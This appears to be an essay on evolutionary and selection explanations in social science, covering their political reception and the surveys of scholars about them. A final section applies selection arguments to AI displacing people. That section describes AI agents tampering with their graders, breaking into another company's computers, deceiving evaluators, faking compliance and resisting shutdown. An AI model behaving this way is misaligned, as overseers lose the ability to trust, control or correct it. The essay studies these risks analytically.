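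Hodgson and Knudsen do not claim that ideas are like genes, so many objections based on the differences between culture and biology do not refute their position. But principles general enough to apply despite such differences will not help an economist learn much about a particular industry. Richard Nelson, a founder of modern evolutionary economics, made roughly this complaint in 2007. He thought economists should start from the processes they observe and build their theories around them. Hodgson and Knudsen answered that it is sounder to start from a theory that captures the main features of those processes and derive testable hypotheses from it. Levallois doubts that analytical arguments will resolve this dispute. Results might resolve it if one side's method repeatedly led to discoveries that the other's had missed.

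### Bagg on whether it helps

Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, distinguishes the idea that culture changes by a Darwinian process from the idea that social science can therefore become much simpler. He points out that after some forty years of discussion, sociology and history journals are not full of measurements of cultural fitness. This might be because the measurements are not worth making, or because few social scientists have wanted to try.

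Bagg argues that selection explanations would be less useful in social science than in biology even if every practice of interest to social scientists were an adaptation, which is more than most selectionists claim. Biologists find it useful to suppose that a puzzling trait is an adaptation because an animal has only a few basic problems, such as finding food, avoiding predators and getting a mate, and they can check each one. A human practice can spread for far more reasons, and many of them conflict. For example, some people might move to the United States for the opportunities of capitalism, while others might join the Islamic State because they reject capitalist modernity.

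Theories of cultural selection often appeal to prestige, since people tend to copy those they admire. Bagg accepts this, but points out that historians must still explain why a given practice was prestigious in a given place, which they were already trying to do. He makes the same point with economic examples. If a new machine makes widgets more cheaply, firms that use it will attract investors and grow, and other firms will buy one. This is selection, but everyone involved can already see why the machine spreads, so calling it selection adds nothing to the explanation. The internal organisation of successful firms is harder to understand, but advising people to look for whatever makes these firms efficient doesn't help, because managers and investors are already looking for it.

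Bagg makes an exception for the linguists and archaeologists who use biologists' methods to trace the family trees of languages and artefacts. He also thinks economists have learned from evolutionary economics that the sensible behaviour of surviving firms doesn't show that their executives are rational.

I think Bagg understates the importance of that last concession. The workshops show that an industry can respond to wages even if no manager does, and an investigator who asked only managers would get the explanation wrong. Historians who explain a change in customs by asking why people changed their minds can make the same mistake, if the old custom declined because the people who held it had fewer children.

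Bagg also draws practical lessons that seem larger than his main thesis. He argues that a practice can persist without benefiting anyone, and that persuading some people to give up a harmful practice will not end it if others can gain by taking it up. Once some societies had found advanced weapons useful in war, others had to adopt them or risk conquest. The remedy is to change the conditions that make the practice advantageous. Bagg says these lessons hardly bear on why people engage in one practice rather than another. But if rulers keep an army because unarmed neighbours were conquered, those conquests are surely part of the explanation.

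### What a selection explanation has to show

A selection explanation of a particular practice should establish the following:

- what the variants are, in terms clear enough for someone else to count them the same way;
- how they last or pass from one holder to another, and that they do so for long enough while conditions stay roughly the same;
- that holders of one variant survived or spread more than others, in a comparison that includes those that failed;
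- that the practice caused the difference, rather than luck, location or something else the successful holders shared;
- whether its holders grew, others copied it, or someone imposed it;
- that deliberate planning does not explain the result just as well.

These requirements would be the same if nobody had used Darwin to defend an empire or a steel trust. The same is true of Penrose's point about decisions, Elster's demand for feedback, Fracchia and Lewontin's doubts about units and Bagg's doubts about usefulness. Penrose's suspicion that biological analogies favour conservatives is the exception, since she took it largely from Hofstadter's history. But most of these objections are too recent to explain why selection explanations lost favour. American sociologists had largely abandoned them by the 1920s, some fifty years before Elster listed his conditions. Boas's criticism of the comparative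 method and Marx's complaint about empty phrases were already available by then, and they were good reasons to demand better evidence but not to stop looking for it.

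## How far political association explains the resistance

American sociologists gave up selection explanations two decades before Hofstadter's book made the accusation of "social Darwinism" familiar, so fear of that label cannot explain why they did so. Hodgson suspects that this fear helped keep such explanations out of social science after 1945, though he concedes the motive is hard to measure.

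The suspicion has testable consequences. If social scientists avoided selection explanations because of their political history, those who used them openly should have struggled to get a hearing, and others should have disguised their use of them. Theories about firms and customs should have met resistance along with theories about heredity, since critics had called both social Darwinism.

### The attack on *Sociobiology*

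The best evidence for Hodgson's view comes from 1975, when Edward O. Wilson, a Harvard expert on ants, published *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis*. Most of the book used natural selection to explain the social behaviour of animals. The last chapter extended the approach to humans and suggested that evolved tendencies might partly explain why men and women do different work and why groups go to war.

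That November a group of academics, schoolteachers, doctors and students in the Boston area replied with an open letter, *Against “Sociobiology”* (Allen, Beckwith and colleagues, 1975). It began with Darwin and Spencer and treated Wilson's book as the latest attempt to revive a dangerous kind of theory. Such theories, the group wrote in a passage quoted by The Harvard Crimson, had "provided an important basis" for American sterilisation and immigration laws, and for the eugenic policies that led to the Nazi gas chambers. Science for the People, the radical scientists' organisation behind the letter, made the same charge in its review *Sociobiology*, after citing a remark attributed to John D. Rockefeller that the growth of a large business is "merely a survival of the fittest". Hofstadter had used that quotation in 1944, though it probably came from Rockefeller's son.

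Wilson protested in The New York Review of Books that the letter was "an openly partisan attack" and that on the most crucial points he had said the opposite of what it claimed. The following year Wilson (1976) complained that his accusers' method was to give a scientist "a label" and associate him with deeds that decent people find repellent. Hodgson suspects something very similar. Protesters also poured water over Wilson's head at a scientific meeting a few years later.

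Some of Wilson's defenders conclude that the critics had no scientific motive. Garlapati (2021), in *E.O. Wilson's Sociobiology and the Marxist Response*, argues that "socio-political inclinations" drove them, and notes that their most prominent member, Richard Lewontin, was an avowed Marxist. The critics did put politics first. Allen and colleagues (1976) wrote that the issue was how such theories help to justify existing institutions, such as competition and men's domination of women, not any author's motives. When the philosopher Stuart Hampshire criticised Wilson's next book on philosophical grounds in 1978, they wrote to The New York Review of Books that he had neglected the social and political issues at the heart of the controversy.

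But critics with political motives may still find real faults. Wilson's critics also objected that he had no evidence of genes for the human behaviour he discussed, which was largely true in 1975. Garlapati himself reports Wilson's later estimate that perhaps 10% of human behaviour is genetic and 90% environmental. Wilson offered this as a rough figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured it.

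The critics' target was biological determinism, not selection in general. Five years before the 1975 charge, Lewontin had set out conditions for selection that did not require genes, and nothing in the charge applies to a theory in which one way of keeping accounts displaces another. A sociologist watching the quarrel from a distance might have missed the difference and avoided evolution. Even if many did so, the subject kept growing. Skorokhodov, in *Исследовательская программа «Новая эволюционная социология»*, a 2026 Russian review of evolutionary sociology, reports that the debates over sociobiology sped up the spread of evolutionary approaches in sociology and neighbouring fields. In one of the programmes he reviews, led by Jonathan Turner, a type of social selection is even called "Spencerian".

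### Nelson and Winter on routines

A scholar who feared the label of social Darwinism might have used selection without naming its source. The obvious candidates are the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whose *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) barely mentions Darwin. They describe a firm as a set of routines, such as rules for setting output, replacing machines and budgeting for research. Routines differ between firms and last because employees keep repeating them. Profitable firms expand, so their routines govern a growing share of the industry, while firms that do badly search for new routines or copy a rival's. The theory contains variation, retention and selection, and it became the starting point for most later evolutionary economics.

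Nelson and Winter's silence about Darwin is weak evidence that they feared being associated with Spencer. They put the word "evolutionary" in their title, compared routines to genes, and acknowledged borrowing the idea of natural selection from biology. They called their theory "unabashedly Lamarckian" because firms change their routines when they are in trouble and keep what they learn. Anyone hoping to avoid the association would have chosen other words. A more ordinary explanation is that they were building on economists and organisation theorists such as Alchian, Joseph Schumpeter and Herbert Simon, and did not need Darwin for the simulations they wanted to run. Penrose's citation of Hofstadter is better evidence that the history of social Darwinism influenced an economist.

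### The return of evolution in anthropology and sociology

Leslie White, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, defended Morgan and Tylor in print in the 1930s and 1940s, when Boas's students dominated the discipline. He proposed that culture advances as people harness more energy per head each year, or as their tools use it more efficiently. A society that relies on muscle can support few specialists, one with crops and draught animals can support more, and one with coal more still. Julian Steward, who taught at Columbia and later at Illinois, rejected the idea that all societies develop in the same sequence. He compared regions where early states had arisen, including Mesopotamia, Egypt, China, Mexico and Peru, and argued that similar environments and technologies had led to similar institutions. He called this approach "multilinear evolution".

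Steward trained a generation of well-known anthropologists, and White became president of the American Anthropological Association in 1964. Their careers show that an American social scientist could advocate evolution soon after the war against Hitler and still succeed. They are weaker evidence about selection, because White's law describes a direction of change, much as a stage theory does, and Steward mostly explained how a society adapts to its surroundings, without tracing which societies failed to adapt and disappeared.

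Skorokhodov dates the corresponding revival in sociology to the 1960s. Talcott Parsons was one of its leaders. In "Evolutionary Universals in Society" (1964) he looked for inventions so useful that many societies arrive at them independently, as many animal lineages evolved eyes. His list began with language, kinship, religion and technology, which every human society has. He then added social stratification, bureaucracy, money and markets, a general legal system and, finally, democratic association. He argued that each increases a society's capacity to adapt, and that societies without them are at a disadvantage where natural selection operates, though they may survive in a protected niche. He predicted that communist states would either move towards electoral democracy or fall back into less effective forms.

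Parsons gave little evidence that selection had spread any of these institutions, so the article is open to Elster's complaint about missing feedback. It also made him a social Darwinist by his own 1932 definition, which covered any use of selection to explain society. Yet he published it in the *American Sociological Review*, the discipline's leading journal, with no obvious damage to his reputation.

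Gerhard Lenski, another American sociologist of the 1960s, relied on selection more directly. He asked why so few of the societies that existed ten thousand years ago have survived, and answered that societies with more productive technology had repeatedly conquered, absorbed or displaced the others. He taught this in *Human Societies*, an undergraduate textbook first published in 1970 that went through many editions.

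### Organizational ecology

Organizational ecology is the hardest case for Hodgson's suspicion. Michael Hannan and John Freeman launched it in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1977, only two years after the letter against Wilson. They asked why there are so many kinds of organisations, as an ecologist had earlier asked about animals. Most theorists assumed that organisations adapt to changes in their surroundings. Hannan and Freeman thought that many cannot adapt quickly enough, because they have money tied up in specialised equipment, managers who would lose by the change, and customs or contracts that hinder it. If so, an industry changes mainly because some types of organisation close and others open.

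Their model comes from the ecology of competing species. Let *N*₁ and *N*₂ be the numbers of two types of organisation. The first type grows at the rate

*r*₁ × *N*₁ × (*K*₁ − *N*₁ − *aN*₂) ÷ *K*₁

where *r*₁ is how fast the type would grow with unlimited resources, *K*₁ is how many of them the environment could support if the other type did not exist, and *a* measures how much each member of the second type takes from the first. A matching equation describes the second type.

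For example, suppose a city could support 100 diners if it had no cafés, or 80 cafés if it had no diners. If each café takes half as much trade from the diners as another diner would, and each diner does the same to the cafés, the city ends up with 80 diners and 40 cafés. If the two compete for exactly the same customers, so that *a* equals one in both equations, all the cafés eventually close and 100 diners remain.

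In later work Hannan, Freeman and their colleagues added the effect of familiarity. When a type of organisation is rare, each new example makes it seem more normal to customers, lenders and officials, so more people start one. Once there are many, competition outweighs this effect, so fewer open and more close. The researchers checked the predicted rise and fall against long records of American labour unions, newspapers and breweries, which included both failed and surviving organisations.

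This programme became one of the main branches of organisational sociology, though it had many critics. Charles Perrow objected that it left out power, since large corporations help create the environment that supposedly selects them. Others doubted that organisations are as slow to change as the theory requires. Perrow's criticism is partly political, but it is much closer to Penrose's argument about lobbying than to the charge that Wilson was helping to revive eugenics.

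Some social scientists may have avoided selection explanations for fear of their political associations, even though organizational ecology flourished. Many organizational ecologists worked in business schools, where comparing markets to natural selection was less likely to offend, and a historian or cultural anthropologist may have faced more disapproval. But the favourable reception of Hannan and Freeman's work suggests that social scientists objected mainly to claims about people's heredity rather than to selection as such.

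### What scholars tell survey researchers

The surveys of scholars' attitudes are all recent, so they are better evidence of resistance today than in the decades after the war. Horowitz, Yaworsky and Kickham (2014), in *Whither the Blank Slate*, surveyed 155 sociological theorists and found them about evenly divided over whether evolutionary reasoning applies to a range of human tendencies. Political identity was a significant predictor of their answers. According to a journalist's summary reposted in Isegoria's *Liberals deny science, too* (2014), about 57% of the sociologists were liberal, 29% radical and 5% conservative. Nearly 60% found it plausible that people have an inborn taste for fat and sugar, but only 36% found it plausible that men tend to be more promiscuous than women because of an evolved reproductive strategy.

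The same sociologists were much more willing to accept that some people are born with more intellectual potential than others, which about 81% found plausible. That belief was central to eugenics, whereas male promiscuity was not. If the memory of sterilisation laws had turned sociologists against biology, one would expect them to resist the claim about intellect more. Current arguments about the sexes seem a more likely influence. Research on public opinion is consistent with this. *Does Biology Justify Ideology* reports that American liberals are more likely than conservatives to attribute sexual orientation to genes, and concludes that people on both sides tend to accept genetic explanations that support their policies. It found no significant link between ideology and genetic explanations of individual differences in intelligence or violence.

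David Buss and William von Hippel asked 335 social psychologists, most of them American, about evolution and politics. *Do social psychologists have an ideological aversion to evolutionary psychology* (Jarrett, 2018) reports that nearly all accepted that humans evolved, but they split over whether evolutionary theory applies to human psychology. Their views on three of five contentious statements about sex differences explained a small but statistically significant part of the variation in their politics and in their position on evolutionary theory. Many also said it would be bad if such findings were widely reported.

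This last answer shows that social psychologists worry about the consequences of biological claims, which is part of what Hodgson suspects. It does not show that the worry makes them reject the claims, since a person can think a finding both true and harmful. Politics also cannot explain much of the split in this sample. About 95% of the respondents were mostly liberal, so people with similar politics must have disagreed about evolution. Buss and von Hippel are evolutionary psychologists and have some interest in blaming ideology.

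A larger survey compared more than 600 scholars in 22 disciplines. According to Jarrett (2017), in *Scholars who believe nurture trumps nature*, psychologists, economists, philosophers and political scientists gave more weight to genes, while sociologists, anthropologists and most scholars in the humanities gave more weight to the environment. These results are hard to apply to selection explanations because the survey's definition of environmental determinism, quoted in Daily Nous' *Beliefs About Genetic & Environmental Determinism By Discipline*, includes the belief that "culture operates independently of genetics". Ritchie and Veblen more or less believed this, and it was their reason for applying selection to institutions, so a modern follower of theirs would score as opposed to biology despite using selection explanations.

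Only the surveys of anthropologists come close to addressing the right question. For *Gender and Politics Among Anthropologists in the Units of Selection Debate* (2014), Yaworsky, Horowitz and Kickham wrote to 681 evolutionary anthropologists at American graduate departments and received 175 usable replies. They asked whether "the logic of natural selection can and should be applied to cultural phenomena". Of the 144 who expressed a view, 71% agreed. On a separate question, about 79% of those with a view thought that selection among groups with different cultures had been important in human social evolution.

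These respondents already used evolutionary theory, so a general aversion to Darwin can hardly explain why more than a quarter of them rejected its application to culture. Some presumably shared the doubts about units and inheritance that Fracchia and Lewontin raised. One respondent, however, claimed to have met political resistance among colleagues, and mocked cultural anthropologists for arguing that natural selection is "a neoliberal logic of production".

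For *Anthropology's Science Wars* (2019), Horowitz, Yaworsky and Kickham surveyed anthropologists of every kind in October 2016 and received 301 usable replies, a response rate of 19%. They asked whether evolutionary biological perspectives contribute significantly to explaining key aspects of human cultures. Overall, 57% agreed and 23% disagreed, but answers differed widely between groups.

| Group | Agree | Disagree |
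|---|---|---|
| Biological anthropologists | 77% | 8% |
| Archaeologists | 61% | 17% |
| Cultural anthropologists | 41% | 38% |
| Moderates | 55% | 12% |
| Liberals | 62% | 21% |
| Radicals | 31% | 43% |
| Men | 65% | 18% |
| Women | 45% | 29% |

Radicals were half as likely as liberals to agree, which suggests a political explanation, but training could account for part of the gap if more of the radicals were cultural anthropologists. When Horowitz and colleagues adjusted for subfield, gender and politics together, biological anthropologists still agreed significantly more and women significantly less, while the political differences were no longer statistically significant. That result doesn't rule out a political effect, because the study compared each political group with the conservatives and libertarians, of whom there were five in the whole sample. The adjusted figures still put radicals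 almost half a point below liberals on a five-point scale, a gap about as large as the one between women and men.

Even a solid correlation would leave the motive uncertain. Radicals might reject evolutionary explanations because they dislike the implications, or they might be harder to convince because they have read more of the history of eugenics. Some people might also have become radicals and cultural anthropologists for the same reason, such as an interest in how power shapes beliefs. There is little evidence that researchers who use evolutionary explanations are secretly conservative. Lyle and Smith (2012) found that graduate students in evolutionary anthropology were very liberal and had voted overwhelmingly for a liberal presidential candidate in 2008.

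Scholars may also resist biology to protect their subject's boundaries. The sociologist Jeremy Freese bets that most evolutionary researchers would blame academic politics for the neglect of their work. He adds that many sociologists define their field less by its questions than by the kind of answer it gives, which excludes answers from biology. Williams and Montgomery (2018), in *Synthesizing Proximate and Distal Levels of Explanation*, trace sociology's aversion to biology back to Durkheim, and also blame the rejection of Wilson's book and the discipline's commitment to solving social problems. Someone who wants to reduce poverty or crime is likely to look for causes that a government can change. This is a political reason to neglect heredity, but it is unrelated to fear of being called a Social Darwinist. It also doesn't justify neglecting selection among institutions, because a government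 can often change the conditions institutions face.

On this evidence, political association explains much of the reaction to Wilson and probably some of the continuing resistance to explanations of sex differences. It explains rather little of the neglect of theories like Veblen's. Sociologists who applied selection to organisations were able to publish in journals, get jobs and find readers, and no one has surveyed other sociologists about whether they avoid such theories and why.

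### How to separate the reasons

An experiment could do better than these surveys by varying the possible reasons independently. Researchers might send social scientists a short summary of an imaginary study of why one type of firm replaced another, and randomly change three things in it:

- The wording. Some readers would see "natural selection" and a reference to Darwin, and others would see "differences in survival" with the same data.
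- The political message. In one version worker-owned firms outlast firms owned by investors, and in the other they fail.
- The quality of the evidence. One version would include the firms that closed and show what caused the difference, while the other would describe only the survivors.

The respondents would rate the evidence, then say whether they would publish a similar explanation under their own names. If the Darwinian wording lowered the ratings whatever the evidence and the message, the label would be causing some of the resistance. Readers' politics would be affecting their judgment if they rated the same evidence higher when they liked the result. The message has to vary in both directions, because *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* found that liberals and conservatives alike misread study results that conflicted with their attitudes. Respondents who thought the evidence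 good but did not want their names on it would be showing the fear that Hodgson suspects. A further version, in which the winning firms succeed because of their owners' inherited talents, would test whether readers are really objecting to heredity.

The experiment would need a large sample. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need about 350 people for the usual 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between the two wordings. They would need about 1,400 to detect a 0.3-point difference in the wording's effect on liberals and radicals, even if the two groups are the same size. With response rates like those of the anthropology surveys, they would have to write to about 7,000 scholars.

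Even then, the results would describe today's scholars, not those of 1950. For the earlier period, the most useful records would be referees' reports on selectionist papers, if journals and authors kept them. Historians could count how often a referee brought up eugenics or the Nazis, and check whether the same referee also found fault with the evidence.

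## Selection arguments about AI displacing people

Since 2023, researchers who worry about artificial intelligence have used selection to make predictions. They have made two arguments that competition could leave people with little control over their own future. In the first, AI systems compete and the winners are selfish. In the second, firms, states and cultural forms compete, and the AI systems they use may be perfectly obedient. Readers easily confuse the two arguments, but an objection that defeats one may not apply to the other.

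### Hendrycks on selfish agents

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, is mainly concerned with future AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate what has worked.
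3. Some kinds of agent will spread faster than others.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will be strong enough to weaken the safety measures that might otherwise decide which agents spread.
5. The agents that spread fastest will tend to be selfish.
6. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish, and if they are also more intelligent than people, people may lose control of them.

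The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions for selection, which Hendrycks cites, and they are easy to accept. Hendrycks compares AI agents to web browsers, whose designs can spread or disappear even though browsers don't have offspring. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and safer rivals, and Microsoft's replacement for it now runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

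To support the premise about competition, Hendrycks describes how AI has changed since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its makers could read. Its successors learned from games or text, and they performed better but were much harder to understand. Developers gave up the ability to inspect their systems because rivals who did so got better results. This is decent evidence that performance has won out over transparency in how AI is built, but it does not show that the resulting systems are selfish.

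Hendrycks supports the premise about selfishness mostly with imagined pairs of AI agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. In another pair, one agent is easy to switch off, while the other lasts longer because a firm's daily work has come to depend on it. An agent that only seems useful may also sell well, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. These agents, like a cuckoo chick, don't need to intend anything.

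Spencer reasoned in the same way when he imagined two tribes that differed in one respect and asked which would win. Such comparisons can show that a trait would be an advantage if everything else were equal, but not how large the advantage is or whether something else outweighs it. For example, a company whose AI agent breaks the law may also lose customers, pay fines and see its managers go to prison.

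Hendrycks's argument also relies on two meanings of "selfish". He uses the word for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, and says an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. This makes the premise close to true by definition, since whatever wins a competition spreads at the expense of something, as Chrome did when it displaced Internet Explorer. But his conclusion that selfish agents could be catastrophic depends on a narrower meaning, which covers deceit, resistance to being switched off and the pursuit of power. An agent's ability to replace clerks is not evidence that it will lie to its owner.

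### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do not rely on selfish AI. By gradual disempowerment they mean that people lose influence bit by bit as economies, states and cultures come to depend less on human participation. Their argument can be divided into these steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures at present give people a fair amount of what they want.
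2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought.
3. AI may come to do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply.
4. Firms and states that rely on AI will then outcompete those that keep relying on people, so the others must follow or lose ground.
5. As institutions need people less, people will have less power over them, and the institutions will have less reason to serve people.
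6. The economy, the state and culture will not reliably correct one another.
7. People could therefore lose their influence for good, and perhaps even their means of survival.

Only the fourth step is about selection among institutions. In the economy, Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind firms that let AI make decisions about investment and supply. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of it, so people have power both as workers and as customers. If AI does the work, both kinds of power shrink. The decline might be hard to notice. In one simple model they present, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks and collapse shortly before it can do everything.

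States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A government with AI officials and AI police could be even less answerable, since its police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

The cultural part of the argument is closest to Veblen and Ritchie. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to hold them and pass them on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which roughly limits the harm it can do. If AI systems can also create and spread ideas, an ideology could survive the ruin of its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues offer a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody and manipulative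 character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then produce the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it lasted partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

The second step, that institutions serve people because they need them, is too simple. Slave plantations needed their workers and treated them atrociously. People get protection from being able to withhold something the institution needs, as strikers, taxpayers and soldiers sometimes can. Kulveit and colleagues partly recognise this when they write about voluntary compliance and refused orders. This correction does not refute their conclusion, because a worker whom AI can replace has little to withhold. But it does mean that laws, unions and votes have mattered as well as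 usefulness, and some of these may last after people stop being useful, just as Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

The third step is a forecast about technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this scenario and another like it, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI systems kept needing human supervisors for most important work, firms that dismissed their supervisors would do worse, and competition would protect the supervisors' jobs.

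### Domestic animals and feral ones

In *The selfish machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but, borrowing a framework from Godfrey-Smith, argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more control intelligent agents have over it, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. They liken AI development to domestication. Breeders chose docile dogs to breed from, and companies and their customers, who decide which AI systems get copied, can likewise choose obedient ones. Even a fiercely competitive market need not produce ruthless AI if buyers don't want it.

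*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the same side, arguing that nothing in the way people select or train AI would give it a desire for power. Wild animals had to compete for resources, so they evolved a drive to take as much as they could. AI systems succeed by satisfying users, so on this view the danger is that they become submissive flatterers.

Hendrycks could agree about the flattery, since he lists appearing useful among the traits that help an agent spread. The dispute is over which other traits come with it. Breeders can only select for what they can see. If a company rewards systems that score well on its tests, it may get systems that do good work or systems that are good at passing tests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding,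 fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in AI training encourages such behaviour. But these agents were not reproducing on their own, and people could still decide whether to build anything like them again.

An equation that Hendrycks himself relies on, the Price equation, makes the disagreement more precise. In words, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next is

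(the effect of some types spreading faster than others) + (the average change between parents and offspring)

Suppose we could score AI systems for selfishness from 0 to 10. Half of them score 2 and half score 6, so the average is 4. If the more selfish half spreads 20% faster, the average rises to about 4.2 in one generation. But if developers also retrain every system before releasing its successor, and retraining lowers each score by half a point, the average falls to about 3.7. Hendrycks expects selfish systems to spread faster and retraining to be weak or easy to fool. Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfish systems will spread faster, because people choose which systems spread. Nobody has measured either the difference in spread or the effect of retraining.

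Boudry and Friederich concede to Hendrycks that natural selection could make highly intelligent AI systems very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision. In May 2026, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry responded to a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels make a similar distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They also warn that AI able to evolve could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. Boudry agrees with the distinction but thinks the feral scenario is further away than they suggest.

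For now domestication is the better description, because people pay for the computers and decide what runs on them. But domestication only ensures that AI systems suit whoever does the breeding, which may not protect anyone else. A guard dog that obeys its owner may still bite the neighbours. Similarly, a company might well want an AI that is honest with its managers but ruthless towards its competitors, its suppliers and the tax office.

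The domestication argument is also no reply to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI systems were as loyal as the best sheepdogs, firms would hand over decisions to them sooner, because they would have less to fear. A government with an army of perfectly obedient machines would no longer need the consent of human soldiers.

### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. He wanted a model to include that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and that they can make contracts with AIs. Economists study such contracts for cases where an employer cannot watch a worker all day and ties pay to results. Under such a contract, an AI that cared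 only about its average reward might do everything its employer wanted, and one that disliked risk would shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work.

The request for a model was reasonable. A model cannot show that something will happen, but to build one, an author has to state how much of each factor the conclusion requires. Cowen was a little unfair to suggest that Hendrycks had ignored the wish to please. Hendrycks names it in the paper as one of the traits that help an AI spread, but does not weigh it against the others. Two models published in 2026 are attempts to weigh these traits against each other.

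Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, imagines AI systems that design their own successors. People cannot control what a system designs, but they decide how much computing power each design gets, which determines how many successors it can have. In biology, R. A. Fisher's theorem is that if offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness can only rise or stay level, as average growth did among the hundred firms. Harris shows that the theorem fails for these AI systems because a successor may have little in common with its designer, so fitness can rise or fall, even to zero.

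Selection does lead to high fitness in Harris's model if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and each system must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only exact copies of itself from then on. The locked copies preserve whatever has worked so far, and the population eventually consists almost entirely of systems close to the highest fitness they can reach.

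Whether that is good for people depends on what they reward. Suppose an evaluator hands out computing power according to how useful a system seems. System A does work worth 8 points and never deceives anyone. System B does work worth 7 but adds 3 points by making its work look better than it is. The evaluator gives A 8 units and B 10, and B takes over. Harris finds that if deception adds to fitness alongside genuine ability, selection produces systems that are both capable and deceptive. He suggests basing rewards on objective tasks instead of human judgement, so that A would win by 8 to 7. This would help only if the systems could not tamper with the scoring, and the agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with theirs. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any change in how people behave.

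Lo and Zhao, who work on finance at MIT, come closer to what Cowen asked for. In their model, an AI lineage consists of many copies with the same software and tendencies. Some copies do work that benefits people, which uses a fraction *c* of the resources they could have used to multiply. The others put all their resources into multiplying, so they grow faster in ordinary times. But each generation has a probability *p* of a failure that strikes the whole lineage at once, perhaps because of a flaw that all the copies share. Copies then survive only if people restore them or the lineage can restore itself. People try to restore the copies that helped them, and they judge correctly with probability *s*.

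The lineage that does best in the long run is often a mixture. If people offer no rewards in ordinary times, the share of helpful copies in the fastest-growing lineage is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*R*/(2*s* − 1)

where *R* is the lineage's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. If the result is below zero, the share is zero, and if it is above one, the share is one. The helpful copies work like insurance, because they cost something every year and pay off in a disaster.

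With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% penalty for helping, 20% of the copies will be helpful if people never misjudge a copy and the lineage cannot restore itself. If people are right only 95% of the time, the share drops to about 15%. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can, the share drops to about 4%. If people are right less than about 85% of the time, helpful behaviour disappears, however much the lineage depends on them.

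In this model, therefore, depending on people does not by itself favor AI lineages that help them. Helping people may make them richer and better able to repair AI systems, but every lineage shares that benefit, including those that never helped. A lineage gains an advantage by helping only if people can tell that it helped and treat it better. Similarly, slave plantations depended on their workers, but the workers could rarely reward a good master or leave a bad one.

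The result changes a great deal if we add Cowen's first ingredient, that people also favour helpful copies in ordinary times by buying more of them. If people can tell which copies are helpful with 90% accuracy, and helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, then a reward worth 12.5% of normal growth is enough for selection to make the entire lineage helpful. Companies that sell AI already offer rewards of this kind, which gives some support to Cowen's optimism about the early days.

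Lo and Zhao also show how the arrangement can break down. AI systems may become so good at restoring themselves that they gain more from investing in their own repair than from helping people. Their numbers may grow until human help is spread too thin to matter. People may stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking burdens those who do it but benefits everyone. Harsh penalties for unhelpful systems can also backfire when the checks are unreliable, since a system may then gain more by faking compliance than by complying. Even if some helpful behaviour survives, there may be too little of it to keep the human population from shrinking. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories that started out identical and differed only in when the failures occurred. In 52% of them, helpful behaviour reached the level people needed within ten human generations.

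Lo and Zhao chose the numbers behind that figure to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data, so it is not a forecast. They also assume that helping people slows an AI system's growth and that unhelpful systems harm people. Their least convincing assumption is that some people inherit a disposition to check on AI systems and others do not. In the model, the checkers leave fewer descendants. Real societies usually pay for such services through taxes, as they do with food inspectors, and they can hire more inspectors in a year. Free riding is still a problem, but it is one for governments to solve within a few years and has little to do with who has children.

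### The hundred firms with AI in charge

Neither model includes firms or states, but the example of the hundred firms can fill part of that gap. Suppose the fifty that grow 10% a year hand their main decisions to AI systems, while the fifty that grow 5% keep human managers in charge. As before, the faster group has 72% of the output after 20 years, although the other firms have grown too. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but decide less and less of what happens.

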